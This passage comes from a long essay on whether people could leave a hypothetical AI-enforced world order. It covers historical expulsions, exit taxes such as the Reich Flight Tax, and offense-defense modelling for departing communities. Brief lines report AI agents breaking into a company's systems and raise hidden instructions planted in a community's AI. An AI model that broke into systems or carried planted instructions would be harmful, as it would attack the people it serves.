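Bookophile's *Refugees Welcome* describes the expulsion as essentially legal, except that notice of only a few days violated the Peace of Westphalia. The Protestant estates were outraged, and the affair became one of the biggest news stories of the time. They had a strong case about the notice, but the treaty gave them no quick way to act on it. Farm servants had to be over the border in eight days, and a guarantor could wait three years for peaceful methods to fail. The protests drew attention to the exiles but did not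 get them home.

An invitation from King Frederick William I of Prussia saved most of them. He needed settlers for East Prussia, which had lost much of its population to plague and war, and in 1732 he issued a patent offering the Salzburgers a home there. German History in Documents and Images' *The Salzburg Protestants are Driven out of Austria and Settle in Prussia* puts the number expelled at about 20,000 and records that they travelled to Prussia between April and July in 26 groups of about 800. Smaller numbers went to the Netherlands and to the British colony of Georgia.

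These figures are hard to reconcile with Bookophile's claim that perhaps a quarter of the exiles died. Twenty-six groups of 800 come to 20,800 people, slightly more than the usual estimate of everyone expelled. Either the groups were smaller than 800, or more people left Salzburg than is usually estimated, or many of the deaths happened on the road north and after arrival. People certainly died in the winter, and they were the ones who had the shortest notice and the least to sell.

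Frederick William was the same king against whom nobody could enforce the ruling of 1723. He wanted more people, so he held on to his own subjects and welcomed another ruler's. The Salzburgers had somewhere to go because a Protestant king happened to have empty farms when they needed them.

### France, 1685

Half a century before Salzburg expelled Protestants who would not convert, France forbade most of its Protestants to leave. Louis XIV's Edict of Fontainebleau banned their worship and ordered pastors who would not convert to leave within a fortnight. It prohibited all other Protestants from emigrating, and men who tried could be sent to the galleys. France had been restricting emigration since 1669, and Louis did not want to lose merchants and craftsmen to his rivals.

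Contemporaries linked the two cases. German History Intersections' *Dialogue between a Salzburg Religious Refugee and a Waldensian (1732)* is an imagined conversation between an exile from Salzburg and one whose community had fled France after the edict. French Protestants, known as Huguenots, left in large numbers despite the ban. Frederick William's grandfather, the Great Elector, offered refuge to 20,000 of them, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Allegorical Depiction of King Frederick William I*. So people could escape without a legal right if another state wanted them and they could slip across the border. But they had to leave secretly with what they could hide, whereas most Salzburg householders had some months to try to sell their farms.

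The Edict of Nantes of 1598 had also given French Protestants a guarantee, allowing them to worship in many places. Henry IV had declared it perpetual and irrevocable, but it was a French law, and his grandson revoked it with another. No prince could undo the Peace of Westphalia so easily, because it was a treaty and repealing it required the other parties' agreement. Firmian therefore had to argue that his decree was consistent with it, which helps to explain why he let the Protestants he expelled leave with any property at all.

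The comparison is rough, because France was also far stronger than Salzburg. A small archbishopric surrounded by other states would have struggled to keep 20,000 people from leaving, even if it had wanted to.

### Why the right worked when it did

Emigrants benefited most from having rival states willing to receive them. The Empire had hundreds of governments, and a family that left one could often reach another within days. Some of those governments shared the emigrants' religion, and many wanted taxpayers and soldiers. The law itself never provided a destination. Even after the states of the new German Confederation agreed in 1815 to let people move freely among them, an emigrant had to find one that would accept him.

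Religious division also gave rulers a reason to restrain themselves. Catholics lived under Protestant princes and Protestants under Catholic ones, so a ruler who mistreated one group could expect retaliation against his fellow believers elsewhere. This protected only religions that had princes of their own. Anabaptists had none, and both treaties left them out.

The courts and guarantors mattered less than the treaty's negotiators must have hoped. They gave emigrants a published standard to appeal to and made the worst violations embarrassing, but they were too slow to help anyone expelled at short notice and could do little against a ruler with a large army.

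A single worldwide enforcer would have no rival states to act as outside guarantors. It would have no fellow believers living under anyone else's rule, so nobody could retaliate against them. It might well keep courts, and these might even rule in favour of leavers, but every government in the world would then be in Prussia's position after 1723, with nobody able to make it obey the courts.

Even if several powers survived, automation could reduce their need for settlers, which did most to help the Salzburgers. Frederick William took in 20,000 of them because he needed people to farm East Prussia. A ruler whose machines did the farming would have less reason to stop his own subjects from leaving, but also less reason to invite settlers from abroad.

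## How can taxes and confiscation defeat a right to leave?

A Lutheran who used the *jus emigrandi* (right to emigrate) in 1555 could leave, but could not take all his property. The emigration clause (reproduced in modern German in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi des Augsburger Religionsfriedens*) let lords keep collecting the *Nachsteuer*, a charge on property leaving the territory, at the local customary rate. The charge, which lawyers also called the *gabella emigrationis*, was often about a tenth, and lords defended it as compensation for the taxes they would lose.

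A charge of a tenth would not stop a family that badly wanted to leave. Custom also gave emigrants some protection, because they could object if a lord suddenly demanded half. But lords did not give up the money easily. In 1722 the emperor wanted settlers bound for Hungary to be exempt from both the charge and the fee for release from serfdom, but the Landgrave of Hesse-Kassel resisted. In 1741 the Teutonic Order, which ruled several German territories, refused to make an exception for an emigrant named Veit Ermel, who had left about a year earlier.

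After the Napoleonic Wars, the *Deutsche Bundesakte* (1815), the founding treaty of the German Confederation, abolished the charge for property that moved from one member state to another. Putting this into practice took a few years. The Confederation's assembly passed a resolution in June 1817, and in August the Karlsruher Zeitung reported that Bavaria had issued an ordinance to apply it, with some further provisions of its own. Some Prussian provinces lay outside the Confederation, so Prussia and the small state of Schwarzburg-Rudolstadt extended the exemption to them in a declaration of March 1818, printed in the Preußische Gesetzsammlung, Prussia's official collection of laws.

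The treaty did not exempt emigrants to America from the charge. Member states could exempt people moving between them because each state lost the charge on those who left but gained settlers who arrived with all their property. A single dominant enforcer would have no neighbour to make this bargain with.

### The Reich Flight Tax

Germany's best-known tax on emigrants began as a response to a financial crisis. In 1931 people were moving money abroad, so the government introduced exchange controls in July and the Reich Flight Tax in December. Anyone who emigrated with assets above 200,000 marks, or a yearly income above 20,000, had to pay 25%. The tax was due to expire at the end of 1932, and that year it raised less than a million marks.

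The Nazi government kept the tax rate but made many more people pay by lowering the asset threshold to 50,000 marks in a law of May 1934. *Fiscal Destruction* (Ritschl 2019), a study of how the German state dispossessed Jews, dates the reduction to 1933. The tax now fell on middle-class families fleeing persecution. Annual revenue from it rose from about 18 million marks in 1933 to 81 million in 1937.

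Officials who suspected a family of planning to emigrate could demand a deposit equal to the tax before the family left. The post office tracked Jews' changes of address, freight firms reported household moves, notaries reported property sales and insurers reported cancelled policies. An AI-enforced order could combine the same information without needing notaries to cooperate.

Emigrants also had to turn their remaining marks into foreign currency. From 1934 the state put the money into blocked accounts and converted only part of it. Ritschl estimates the combined loss from the tax and the limits on conversion:

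| Year | Share converted | Total loss | What the emigrant kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 1934 | 80% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 1935 | 35% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| 1936 | 19% | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| 1937 | 10% | 92.5% | 7.5% |

The real losses were probably larger, because these figures assume that Jewish emigrants got as much foreign currency as other claimants, which Ritschl thinks is clearly wrong. The historian Frank Bajohr's figures for the loss on conversion alone rise from 20% in January 1934 to 65% that August, 81% in October 1936, 90% in June 1938 and 96% in September 1939. The two sets differ for 1934, but in both, emigrants were losing nearly everything by the late 1930s. Between 1933 and 1937, the limits on conversion kept back about 527 million marks, more than twice as much as the tax took.

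Money in a blocked account still legally belonged to the emigrant. The government did not openly confiscate it until November 1941, when it issued a decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship and whatever property they had left behind.

Many emigrants had already lost part of their wealth by selling homes and businesses to buyers who knew the sellers could not wait. Ritschl calculates that the state took at most 70% of the wealth Jews had registered in 1938. Some of the rest went on living costs and poor relief, and German buyers gained the remainder by paying far less than the property was worth.

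The Nazi regime said it wanted Jews to leave, but it made leaving financially ruinous. In a column with the same title, *Fiscal destruction* (2019), Ritschl connects this with a 1936 decision to stop subsidising Jewish emigration and expropriate Jews instead, partly to pay for war preparations. Nazi officials believed that Jews, who were 0.77% of the population, owned up to a fifth of Germany's wealth. Ritschl estimates that their share of the country's physical capital was about the same as their share of its population.

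After the pogrom of November 1938, the government also imposed a levy on Jews who had stayed, at first 20% of their registered wealth and later 25%. Since staying no longer protected their property, the taxes on leaving deterred them less, which contributed to a sharp rise in emigration. But late that year officials cut the foreign currency for emigrants to almost nothing, which trapped many people who were ready to go. In October 1941, as deportations from Germany began, Heinrich Himmler banned Jewish emigration.

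### How three measures add up

Suppose a family owns a house worth 100,000 and has to sell it quickly for 60,000. The state takes a quarter of the proceeds, which leaves 45,000, and then exchanges the rest for foreign currency at half its value. The family arrives abroad with the equivalent of 22,500, or 22.5% of what the house was worth.

The government calls none of these measures confiscation. It can say that the tax discourages capital flight, that the family agreed on the sale price with a private buyer, and that exchange controls apply to everybody. An official who reviewed only one of the measures might honestly find it tolerable.

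Germany's valuation method made this worse. Tax offices assessed property at the price it would fetch under normal conditions and ignored the owner's circumstances. In the example, this would raise the tax from 15,000 to 25,000 and leave the family with only 17,500.

An exit guarantee that limits only the tax would therefore protect people very little. An effective guarantee would have to limit their total loss, measured by what they still have when they arrive.

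### A bill for an education

In August 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a single charge on emigrants with a higher education who were moving to a non-socialist country. They had to repay what the state had spent on their education, which could amount to several years' salary. The charge fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel. Officials argued that the state had trained these doctors and engineers at public expense and that other countries would get the benefit.

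The tax drew protests abroad, including one by American Nobel laureates. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal trading terms to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal tax on it. The Soviet government wanted American trade and stopped collecting the education tax in the spring of 1973.

Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment anyway, and it became law in January 1975. The Soviet government then rejected the trade agreement it had been negotiating. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, since officials could still refuse exit visas even without the tax. Foreign pressure ended the tax but did not make people free to leave, and it ended the tax only because Moscow had something to gain from trade. An enforcer whose machines supplied everything it wanted would have less reason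 to give in to such pressure.

### The case for charging leavers

Some charges on people who leave are easier to defend. Suppose a woman buys shares for $1 million and they rise to $3 million. Many countries tax the gain only when the owner sells, so if she emigrates before selling, the country where she made the gain may never tax it.

Section 877A of the US tax code, enacted in 2008, treats some people as if they had sold everything they own the day before they left the tax system. It applies to people who give up American citizenship or long-term residence, mainly if they have a net worth of at least $2 million or have been paying high income taxes. Moving abroad does not trigger it, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The first $600,000 of gain, adjusted for inflation, is exempt.

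With the original exemption and a 20% tax rate, the woman would owe $280,000, about 9% of her shares' value. If the shares had not risen, she would owe nothing, whereas the Reich Flight Tax would still have taken a quarter of their value. She can put off paying until she sells if she gives security and pays interest, so the tax need not force a hurried sale.

In the 1970s, when many doctors and engineers were leaving poor countries that had paid for their education, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a different kind of tax. Emigrants would pay a surtax on their earnings in rich countries, in one version about 10% for ten years, to fund development in poorer countries. Like the Soviet tax, this treats publicly funded education as a reason to charge people who leave. But they would pay after leaving, out of what they earned abroad, so a doctor who ended up driving a taxi would pay little.

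It is still debatable whether emigrants owe anything for their education. Children don't agree to repay the cost of their schooling, and someone who has worked and paid taxes for twenty years may have repaid it already. Nozick raised this question about people who leave his communities but did not answer it. Collecting the surtax also requires knowing what emigrants earn after they leave. Rich countries could collect it through their own tax offices, but an enforcer that demanded the settlers' accounts every year would be interfering in their lives.

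### What human-rights law allows

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes the right to leave any country. EU Migration Law Blog's *To protect or to forget?* explains that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later made this right legally binding on states. Under its Article 12, states may restrict the right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others.

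The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets these limits in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). A restriction must use precise criteria, be the least intrusive way of achieving its purpose and be proportionate to the interest it protects. It must not "impair the essence of the right" or turn the exception into the rule. For example, a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets. The committee also objects to passport fees well above the cost of issuing a passport, unreasonable delays, and harassing applicants by having them fired or their children expelled from school.

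Raising money is not among the permitted purposes, so a charge designed to profit from departures would be hard to defend. But the General Comment does not mention exit taxes, and a government could argue that collecting unpaid taxes protects public order or the rights of other taxpayers. A tax like section 877A would probably pass this test, while the German measures of 1937 would surely fail it.

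More importantly, the Covenant contains no right to property. It protects a person's freedom to leave but gives her no clear right to take anything with her. A separate UN convention exempts migrant workers' household goods and tools from export duties, but national laws can limit this exemption.

### Debt or deterrent

An exit guarantee needs its own test to distinguish charges that settle a debt from charges that deter people from leaving. One test compares two people who own the same things on the same day, one of whom leaves while the other stays. Let *L* be everything the leaver loses through the order's rules, including losses on forced sales and conversion. Let *S* be what the other person will have to pay on the same property, adjusted for paying later. If *L* equals *S*, leaving only brings forward a debt that both owe. If *L* is larger, the difference, whatever the government calls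 it, is a price for leaving.

An eighteenth-century German subject might have paid 10% if he left and nothing if he stayed, so the whole charge was a price for leaving. In 1937 that price was 92.5%. The Soviet Union charged graduates for their education only if they left, although a defender of the tax could say that those who stayed repaid the state by working for the wages it set.

The American tax does better, because the woman with the shares would normally owe a similar amount if she stayed and sold them. It doesn't fully pass, because if she had stayed and kept them until she died, her heirs could have sold them without paying tax on her gain, so *S* might have been zero. Bhagwati's surtax fails a strict reading of the test, because people who stay don't pay it. But it does much less harm than the Soviet tax, because it takes only a fraction of what people earn after they leave.

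An enforcer could also pass the test by robbing people who stay. The levy of 1938 reduced the financial gap between staying and leaving, but it did not make the taxes on leaving fairer. The charge on people who stay must therefore be a general charge that the enforcer's own supporters pay on the same terms. People who leave also need time to pay, since even a genuine debt can trap someone whose wealth is all in a house or a farm.

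The test should cover the exit share as well. Suppose a leaver is entitled to 100 and the enforcer bills her 90 for her schooling, medical care and use of the roads. She leaves with 10, yet the enforcer can claim to have honoured the guarantee. The guarantee should therefore specify the share after all deductions, and someone other than the enforcer should check the deductions.

### Wealth that works only inside

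An enforcer would not need exit taxes if most of what people owned became worthless when they left. *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025) discusses this problem for communities that govern themselves through blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single member controls. Such a community would often have no border to close, since its members might live on different continents, but it could still make leaving ruinous through what Hope and Ludlow call "golden handcuffs".

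In the paper's example, a member holds all her savings in the community's own currency. She can take the coins with her, but perhaps nobody outside wants them. She may have paid into a pension that the community withholds when she leaves, or locked her property into a contract that the community controls. If she runs a business, most of her customers are probably members too, and the community might forbid them to deal with her once she leaves.

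Hope and Ludlow think a community would find it very hard to stop someone from leaving with bitcoin she held herself. Other assets are harder to move. If a voting token works only with its owner's biometric data, she can't sell it. A new community might give her its own tokens as a reward for loyal membership elsewhere, but nothing obliges it to. Hope and Ludlow expect some communities to let members take their assets out freely, and others to make them leave behind part of the value they have created. They leave open whether there should be general rules against contracts that lock property in, partly because a community may have good reasons to want long-term commitment. They insist that choosing the wrong community should not bind someone to it for life, and they point out that some members will have been born into theirs.

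Losing access to computing power could have the same effect in an AI-enforced order. Suppose a resident has savings of 40 and credits worth 60 for using the enforcer's AI systems. If the credits expire when she leaves, she loses 60% of her wealth without paying any tax. If the enforcer also charges a 25% exit tax and counts the credits at their full value, she owes 25 and leaves with 15. Like the German tax offices, the enforcer would be taxing her on a value she can't obtain.

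The enforcer doesn't cause every loss of this kind. A baker who emigrates loses his regular customers, and nobody has to compensate him for them. An emigrant also usually gives up free hospital care, which the people who remain still pay for. Computing credits that she earned as wages are different, because they are more like a pension, and the order owes them to her. She could use a data centre from an island almost as easily as from next door, so the credits lose their value only because the enforcer cancels them.

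The enforcer could keep an emigrant's credits valid after she left, but it could still cut her off at any time. It could buy the credits back, though they would have to agree on a price. Or it could give her the hardware, which would be safer from interference as long as she had electricity and spare parts. Hardware would suit a departing community better than a single emigrant, because a community could run a small data centre and share the cost of repairs.

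An enforcer could also gradually shift people's wealth from money to credits. If it paid a tenth of wages in credits this year and a little more each year after, leaving would become steadily more expensive even if the emigration law stayed the same. People might even welcome the change if credits bought more at home than money did. To prevent this, the guarantee could let residents exchange earned credits for money or equipment at any time, not only when they applied to leave. They would then find out whether the exchange worked before their departure depended on it.

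## Could a departing community defend itself?

People who leave an AI-enforced order would have less need to trust the enforcer if they could defend what they took. Whether two thousand settlers could hold their island against a state depends partly on the *offense-defense balance*, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made this idea central to the study of war in 1978. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, and whether striking first gives an advantage. When defence is cheaper than attack, small states can hold off larger ones, and a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours much. When attack is cheaper, even a state that wants only to keep what it has may attack out of fear. Jervis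 thought the balance depended mainly on technology and geography. For example, an attacker crossing a mountain range or a sea is exposed while the defender waits behind cover.

### A simple threshold

As a simplification, suppose that a community's military strength is proportional to its resources, and that defending multiplies this strength by *k*. A community with a fraction *s* of all resources can hold out against everyone else combined if *ks* is at least 1 − *s*. If *k* is 3, it needs at least 25% of all resources. A community with 1% needs a *k* of at least 99.

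By this measure, the exit shares that philosophers' principles support are small. The ten leavers in the earlier example, a tenth of the population, would take 8.35% of the order's wealth under Steiner's principle and need a *k* of about 11. Under Otsuka's, they would take 13.46% and need a *k* of about 6.4. If the two thousand settlers left a state of 20 million people with an equal share of everything, they would have 0.01% of its wealth and need a *k* of 9,999.

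The military rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defenders' strength to break through applies to the forces at one point on a front, so it doesn't show that *k* is 3 for a whole war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) also gives a reason not to treat the ratio as fixed. If $3 million spent on attack is just enough to overcome $1 million spent on defence, $6 million may be too little, or more than enough, to overcome $2 million.

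The calculation leaves out surprise, allies and the enforcer's other commitments. The enforcer can choose when to attack, so the settlers have to be ready every day. If *k* is 3, three allied communities with 9% each could hold out together, though each would have to trust the others to fight. If rivals and unrest at home tie down nine tenths of the enforcer's forces, a community with 1% needs a *k* of only 9.9, but a dominant enforcer might have no rivals and little unrest.

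The settlers don't have to be able to defeat the enforcer if they can make it lose more by attacking than the island is worth to it. But arming themselves well enough to do this can be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to prevent war. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter attacks and any wars that happen are also large. Settlers in that position might keep their island but spend most of their exit share on weapons.

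### When both sides have more weapons

Garfinkel and Dafoe study how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. In their model of an invasion, the defender has to spread out its forces because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate its own.

Suppose the island has ten beaches, and each side can usefully fight with at most 100 drones on each beach. Every defending drone destroys three attackers. The settlers divide their drones equally among the beaches, and the enforcer concentrates its drones on as few beaches as possible, with up to 100 on each.

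| Drones on each side | Defenders on each beach | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 70 |
| 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 40 | 0 |

As both sides add drones, the attacker benefits at first because it can overwhelm a thinly defended beach. Eventually the settlers have enough drones to defend every beach, and the attacker has no weak point to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". They think it may apply to France in 1940. The French had not extended their fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so France might have done better if both sides had possessed twice the resources.

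The model is more encouraging for a small community than the threshold was. With 34 drones on every beach, or 340 in total, the settlers could stop a landing by a fleet of any size, because only 100 attackers fit on a beach and the defenders there could destroy 102. The number of drones the settlers need therefore depends on the size of the island, not on how much the enforcer owns.

But the model has only one round of fighting. An enforcer with vastly greater resources could lose a thousand drones on Monday and send another thousand on Tuesday, when the settlers might have few of their own left. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they have not examined this in depth, and their pattern describes what happens when both sides grow together.

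The settlers' prospects are worse against missiles. If each side fires ten, and each of the settlers' missiles has an 80% chance of stopping one of the enforcer's, two will get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, twenty will. The settlers probably couldn't stop them all by firing many more missiles at once, because their own missiles would start to interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but the two are far from certain of this.

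Cyberattacks follow the same pattern as the beaches. Suppose the island's computers have 100 security flaws. If the settlers and the enforcer each find 20 at random, the enforcer will have about 16 that the settlers missed. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, but falls to about 9 if each finds 90. If both had AI that found every flaw, the enforcer would have nothing to exploit until new software introduced more. But if the settlers' AI finds 20 flaws and the enforcer's finds all 100, the enforcer can use 80.

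### Doing without the enforcer's supplies

A community that can repel an invasion may still lose to a blockade. Energy is probably the easiest supply to maintain, because a blockade can't cut off sunlight, but solar panels and batteries wear out, and a reactor needs fuel and spare parts.

Chips are much harder to make, because advanced ones take specialised machines, very pure materials and experts from many countries, far more than two thousand people could provide. The settlers would have to bring a stockpile. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, only about 35% of the stockpile would still work after ten years. The settlers couldn't include an expert in everything, so they would depend on AI for much of their engineering and medicine. As the chips failed, the settlers would lose some of this expertise just when they needed it for repairs.

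The settlers would probably want an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer could not alter or withdraw the copy on the island. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind. On the tests its developer chose, the gap was about two months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

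For defence, the gap in cyber skills between leading open-weight models and the frontier may matter most. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of six to seven months, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

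A model that is months behind the best can fail completely on difficult tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in about half the cases. These tests measure the ability to attack, but a defender also needs to know which flaws an attacker could exploit.

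### Why a few months could matter more

Suppose better AI doubles the strength of a given quantity of resources every year. A community six months behind is then weaker by a factor of about 1.4. If the strength doubles every month instead, the community is weaker by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. A community with 25% of all resources, which needed a *k* of 3 to hold out against an equally advanced enforcer, would then need a *k* of 192. Nobody knows whether progress will become that fast, but the intelligence explosion that Forethought fears would have this kind of effect.

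The measured gaps also depend on someone continuing to release new open-weight models. The leading open-weight models in these tests came from Chinese companies competing with American ones. A single dominant enforcer could forbid such releases, and the settlers' model would then fall another month behind every month unless they could improve it themselves.

Even with an equally good model, the settlers would have fewer chips to run it on. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on powerful data-centre chips. A poor community could still run something useful, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. But an enforcer with a million times as many chips could run a million times as many copies to search for flaws.

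The settlers couldn't safely rely on the mainland's security fixes either, because a published fix reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. If updates reached the island a week late, the enforcer would have an extra week to use such attacks against the settlers.

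An older model can still help a community defend itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article argues that attackers still adapt faster than defenders, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. A small island might have fewer old systems than a hospital, but it would also have fewer people to update them.

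### Technology that favours defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 that people should speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. His examples include more secure software, protection against airborne disease, and equipment that lets people survive a disaster without outside help. He thinks small, free communities do better where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains have helped protect it. If he is right, people who want a real exit guarantee should invest in such technologies now, because they would raise *k* without the enforcer having to give up more of its wealth.

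The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that technologies don't have a fixed tendency to favour attack or defence. Their effect depends on strategy and politics, and a defensive technology such as a missile shield can make war more likely. For instance, if the island had a perfect shield, it could attack the mainland without fear of reprisal. The post concedes that some defensive technologies are promising, particularly in AI and biotechnology, if people develop them carefully.

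A bigger worry for the settlers is that the enforcer could use the same technology. If both sides had good shields, the settlers would be harder to attack, but they could no longer do serious damage to an attacker. Even an air filter would protect an enforcer that planned to release a disease. The settlers would benefit most from technologies that help them more than the enforcer, such as equipment for growing food during a blockade.

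### Defence by distance

Settlers might be safer if they went far enough away. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Beren Millidge, 2025) considers war between civilisations that each control a galaxy, though Millidge notes that he isn't a physicist. A laser beam gives no warning, but whoever fires it has to predict where the target will be millions of years later. A fast projectile can correct its course, but defenders may see it coming and deflect it.

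An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge points out that the fleet can't count on finding equipment there to help it stop, so it must carry its own braking fuel. If stopping one tonne takes nine tonnes of fuel, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes for every tonne it lands.

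An anonymous website, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, lists nine objections to Millidge's argument, including that he underestimates how much laser beams spread. This objection seems sound. After 2.5 million light years, a beam of infrared light from a mirror a kilometre wide would be more than a hundred times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But the extra spread supports his conclusion, because it makes lasers less useful for attacking distant galaxies.

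*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues, by contrast, that conflict between states in space favours the side that attacks and keeps the initiative, and that even a defender has to counterattack immediately. Kleitz and Millidge could both be right, because states would fight mostly near the Earth, where a satellite has little time to react, while an attack from another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive.

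Leavers would begin much closer to Kleitz's situation. They would have to get past the enforcer before distance could protect them, and faster ships might reach their destination first. Distance also wouldn't protect them from anything they carried, such as a hidden instruction in the AI that runs their reactor.

### The enforcer's dilemma

A community with enough resources to defend itself may also have enough to threaten others. If *k* is 3, a community with 25% of all resources can hold out against everyone else, but it can conquer any neighbour with less than about 8.3%. The danger shrinks as defence gets stronger. If *k* is 99, a community needs only 1% to be safe, and with that share it can conquer only neighbours with less than about 0.01%.

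The enforcer also can't make every community secure in this way. If each needs 25%, at most four parties can have that much, including the enforcer. The general limit is *k* + 1 parties, so a guarantee open to thousands of groups could give them all a defensible share only if defence were thousands of times easier than attack.

By the same calculation, an enforcer that kept 75% would have nothing to fear from a community with 25%. But the community might grow faster, ally with others or develop a weapon, such as an engineered disease, that does far more damage than its cost suggests. The enforcer also might not know what the community intends. Jervis emphasised that arming for defence alarms other states less when they can distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, but drones that guard a beach might also be able to cross the sea to attack.

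States have sometimes compromised on this. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three fifths of the American total, and the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications on most of its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was meant to be strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to win far across the ocean. The arrangement depended on distance and on both sides' continued consent, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s. An enforcer that gave settlers enough weapons to defend themselves would probably require inspections or weapons limits in return.

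## What conditions may be attached to leaving?

Even an enforcer that intended to leave the settlers alone would want some assurances about what they did on their island. But every condition it attaches is also a power it keeps over people who have left, and a guarantee with enough conditions would be worth very little. Five conditions have a serious case behind them:

1. The departing community may not attack others.
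2. It may not make weapons of mass destruction.
3. It may not create minds that suffer.
4. It may not threaten to create them.
5. It must let outsiders inspect it.

A duty to let its own members leave is another candidate, with problems of its own.

### Attacks and catastrophic weapons

The ban on attacks is the easiest to justify, because the settlers are asking for the same protection from the mainland. If the guarantee bound only the mainland, the settlers could raid its ports and then claim protection when its ships came after them. The ban is also easy to enforce, because people can usually respond to an attack after it begins and don't have to watch the island beforehand.

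This reasoning fails for a weapon that leaves nobody able to respond. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If technology keeps developing, he suggests, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

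Nuclear weapons were what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization, because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. He also imagines a disease that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, and a single release would kill billions. A community of two thousand could supply many such teams.

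Screening leavers for dangerous people would be a poor substitute for a ban. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose a disaster requires some minimum number of willing people, and this minimum is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between one and a million. Halving the number of willing people then helps only if the minimum lies between the new number and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is about 0.3 of one tenfold range, so halving helps in about 5% of cases.

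Distance may not help either. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a LessWrong post, argues that the more independent civilisations there are, the more likely one of them is to start a catastrophe that spreads across the galaxy. If each of a thousand communities had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. One of the post's examples is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A reader replied that a superintelligence would control the settled regions long before then and could prevent such disasters. That may be right, but it assumes that nobody could leave the superintelligence's control.

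These dangers are speculative. A sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, estimates a 20% to 70% chance that such galactic risks are real, "depending on the day". Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

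The ban is reasonable even if the hypothesis is probably false, since few people leave to develop weapons such as engineered plagues. But it also deprives settlers of weapons that might be the only way to deter a dominant enforcer, which would presumably keep its own.

The sequel also suggests limiting each community's resources to less than it would need to cause a catastrophe. The enforcer would then only have to measure what a community owned, without watching what it did. This might work for dangers that require the energy of a star, but not for a disease that five people can make. Communities could also pool their resources, so the enforcer would have to police their alliances. And a community kept below the limit might never have enough to defend itself.

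### Minds that suffer

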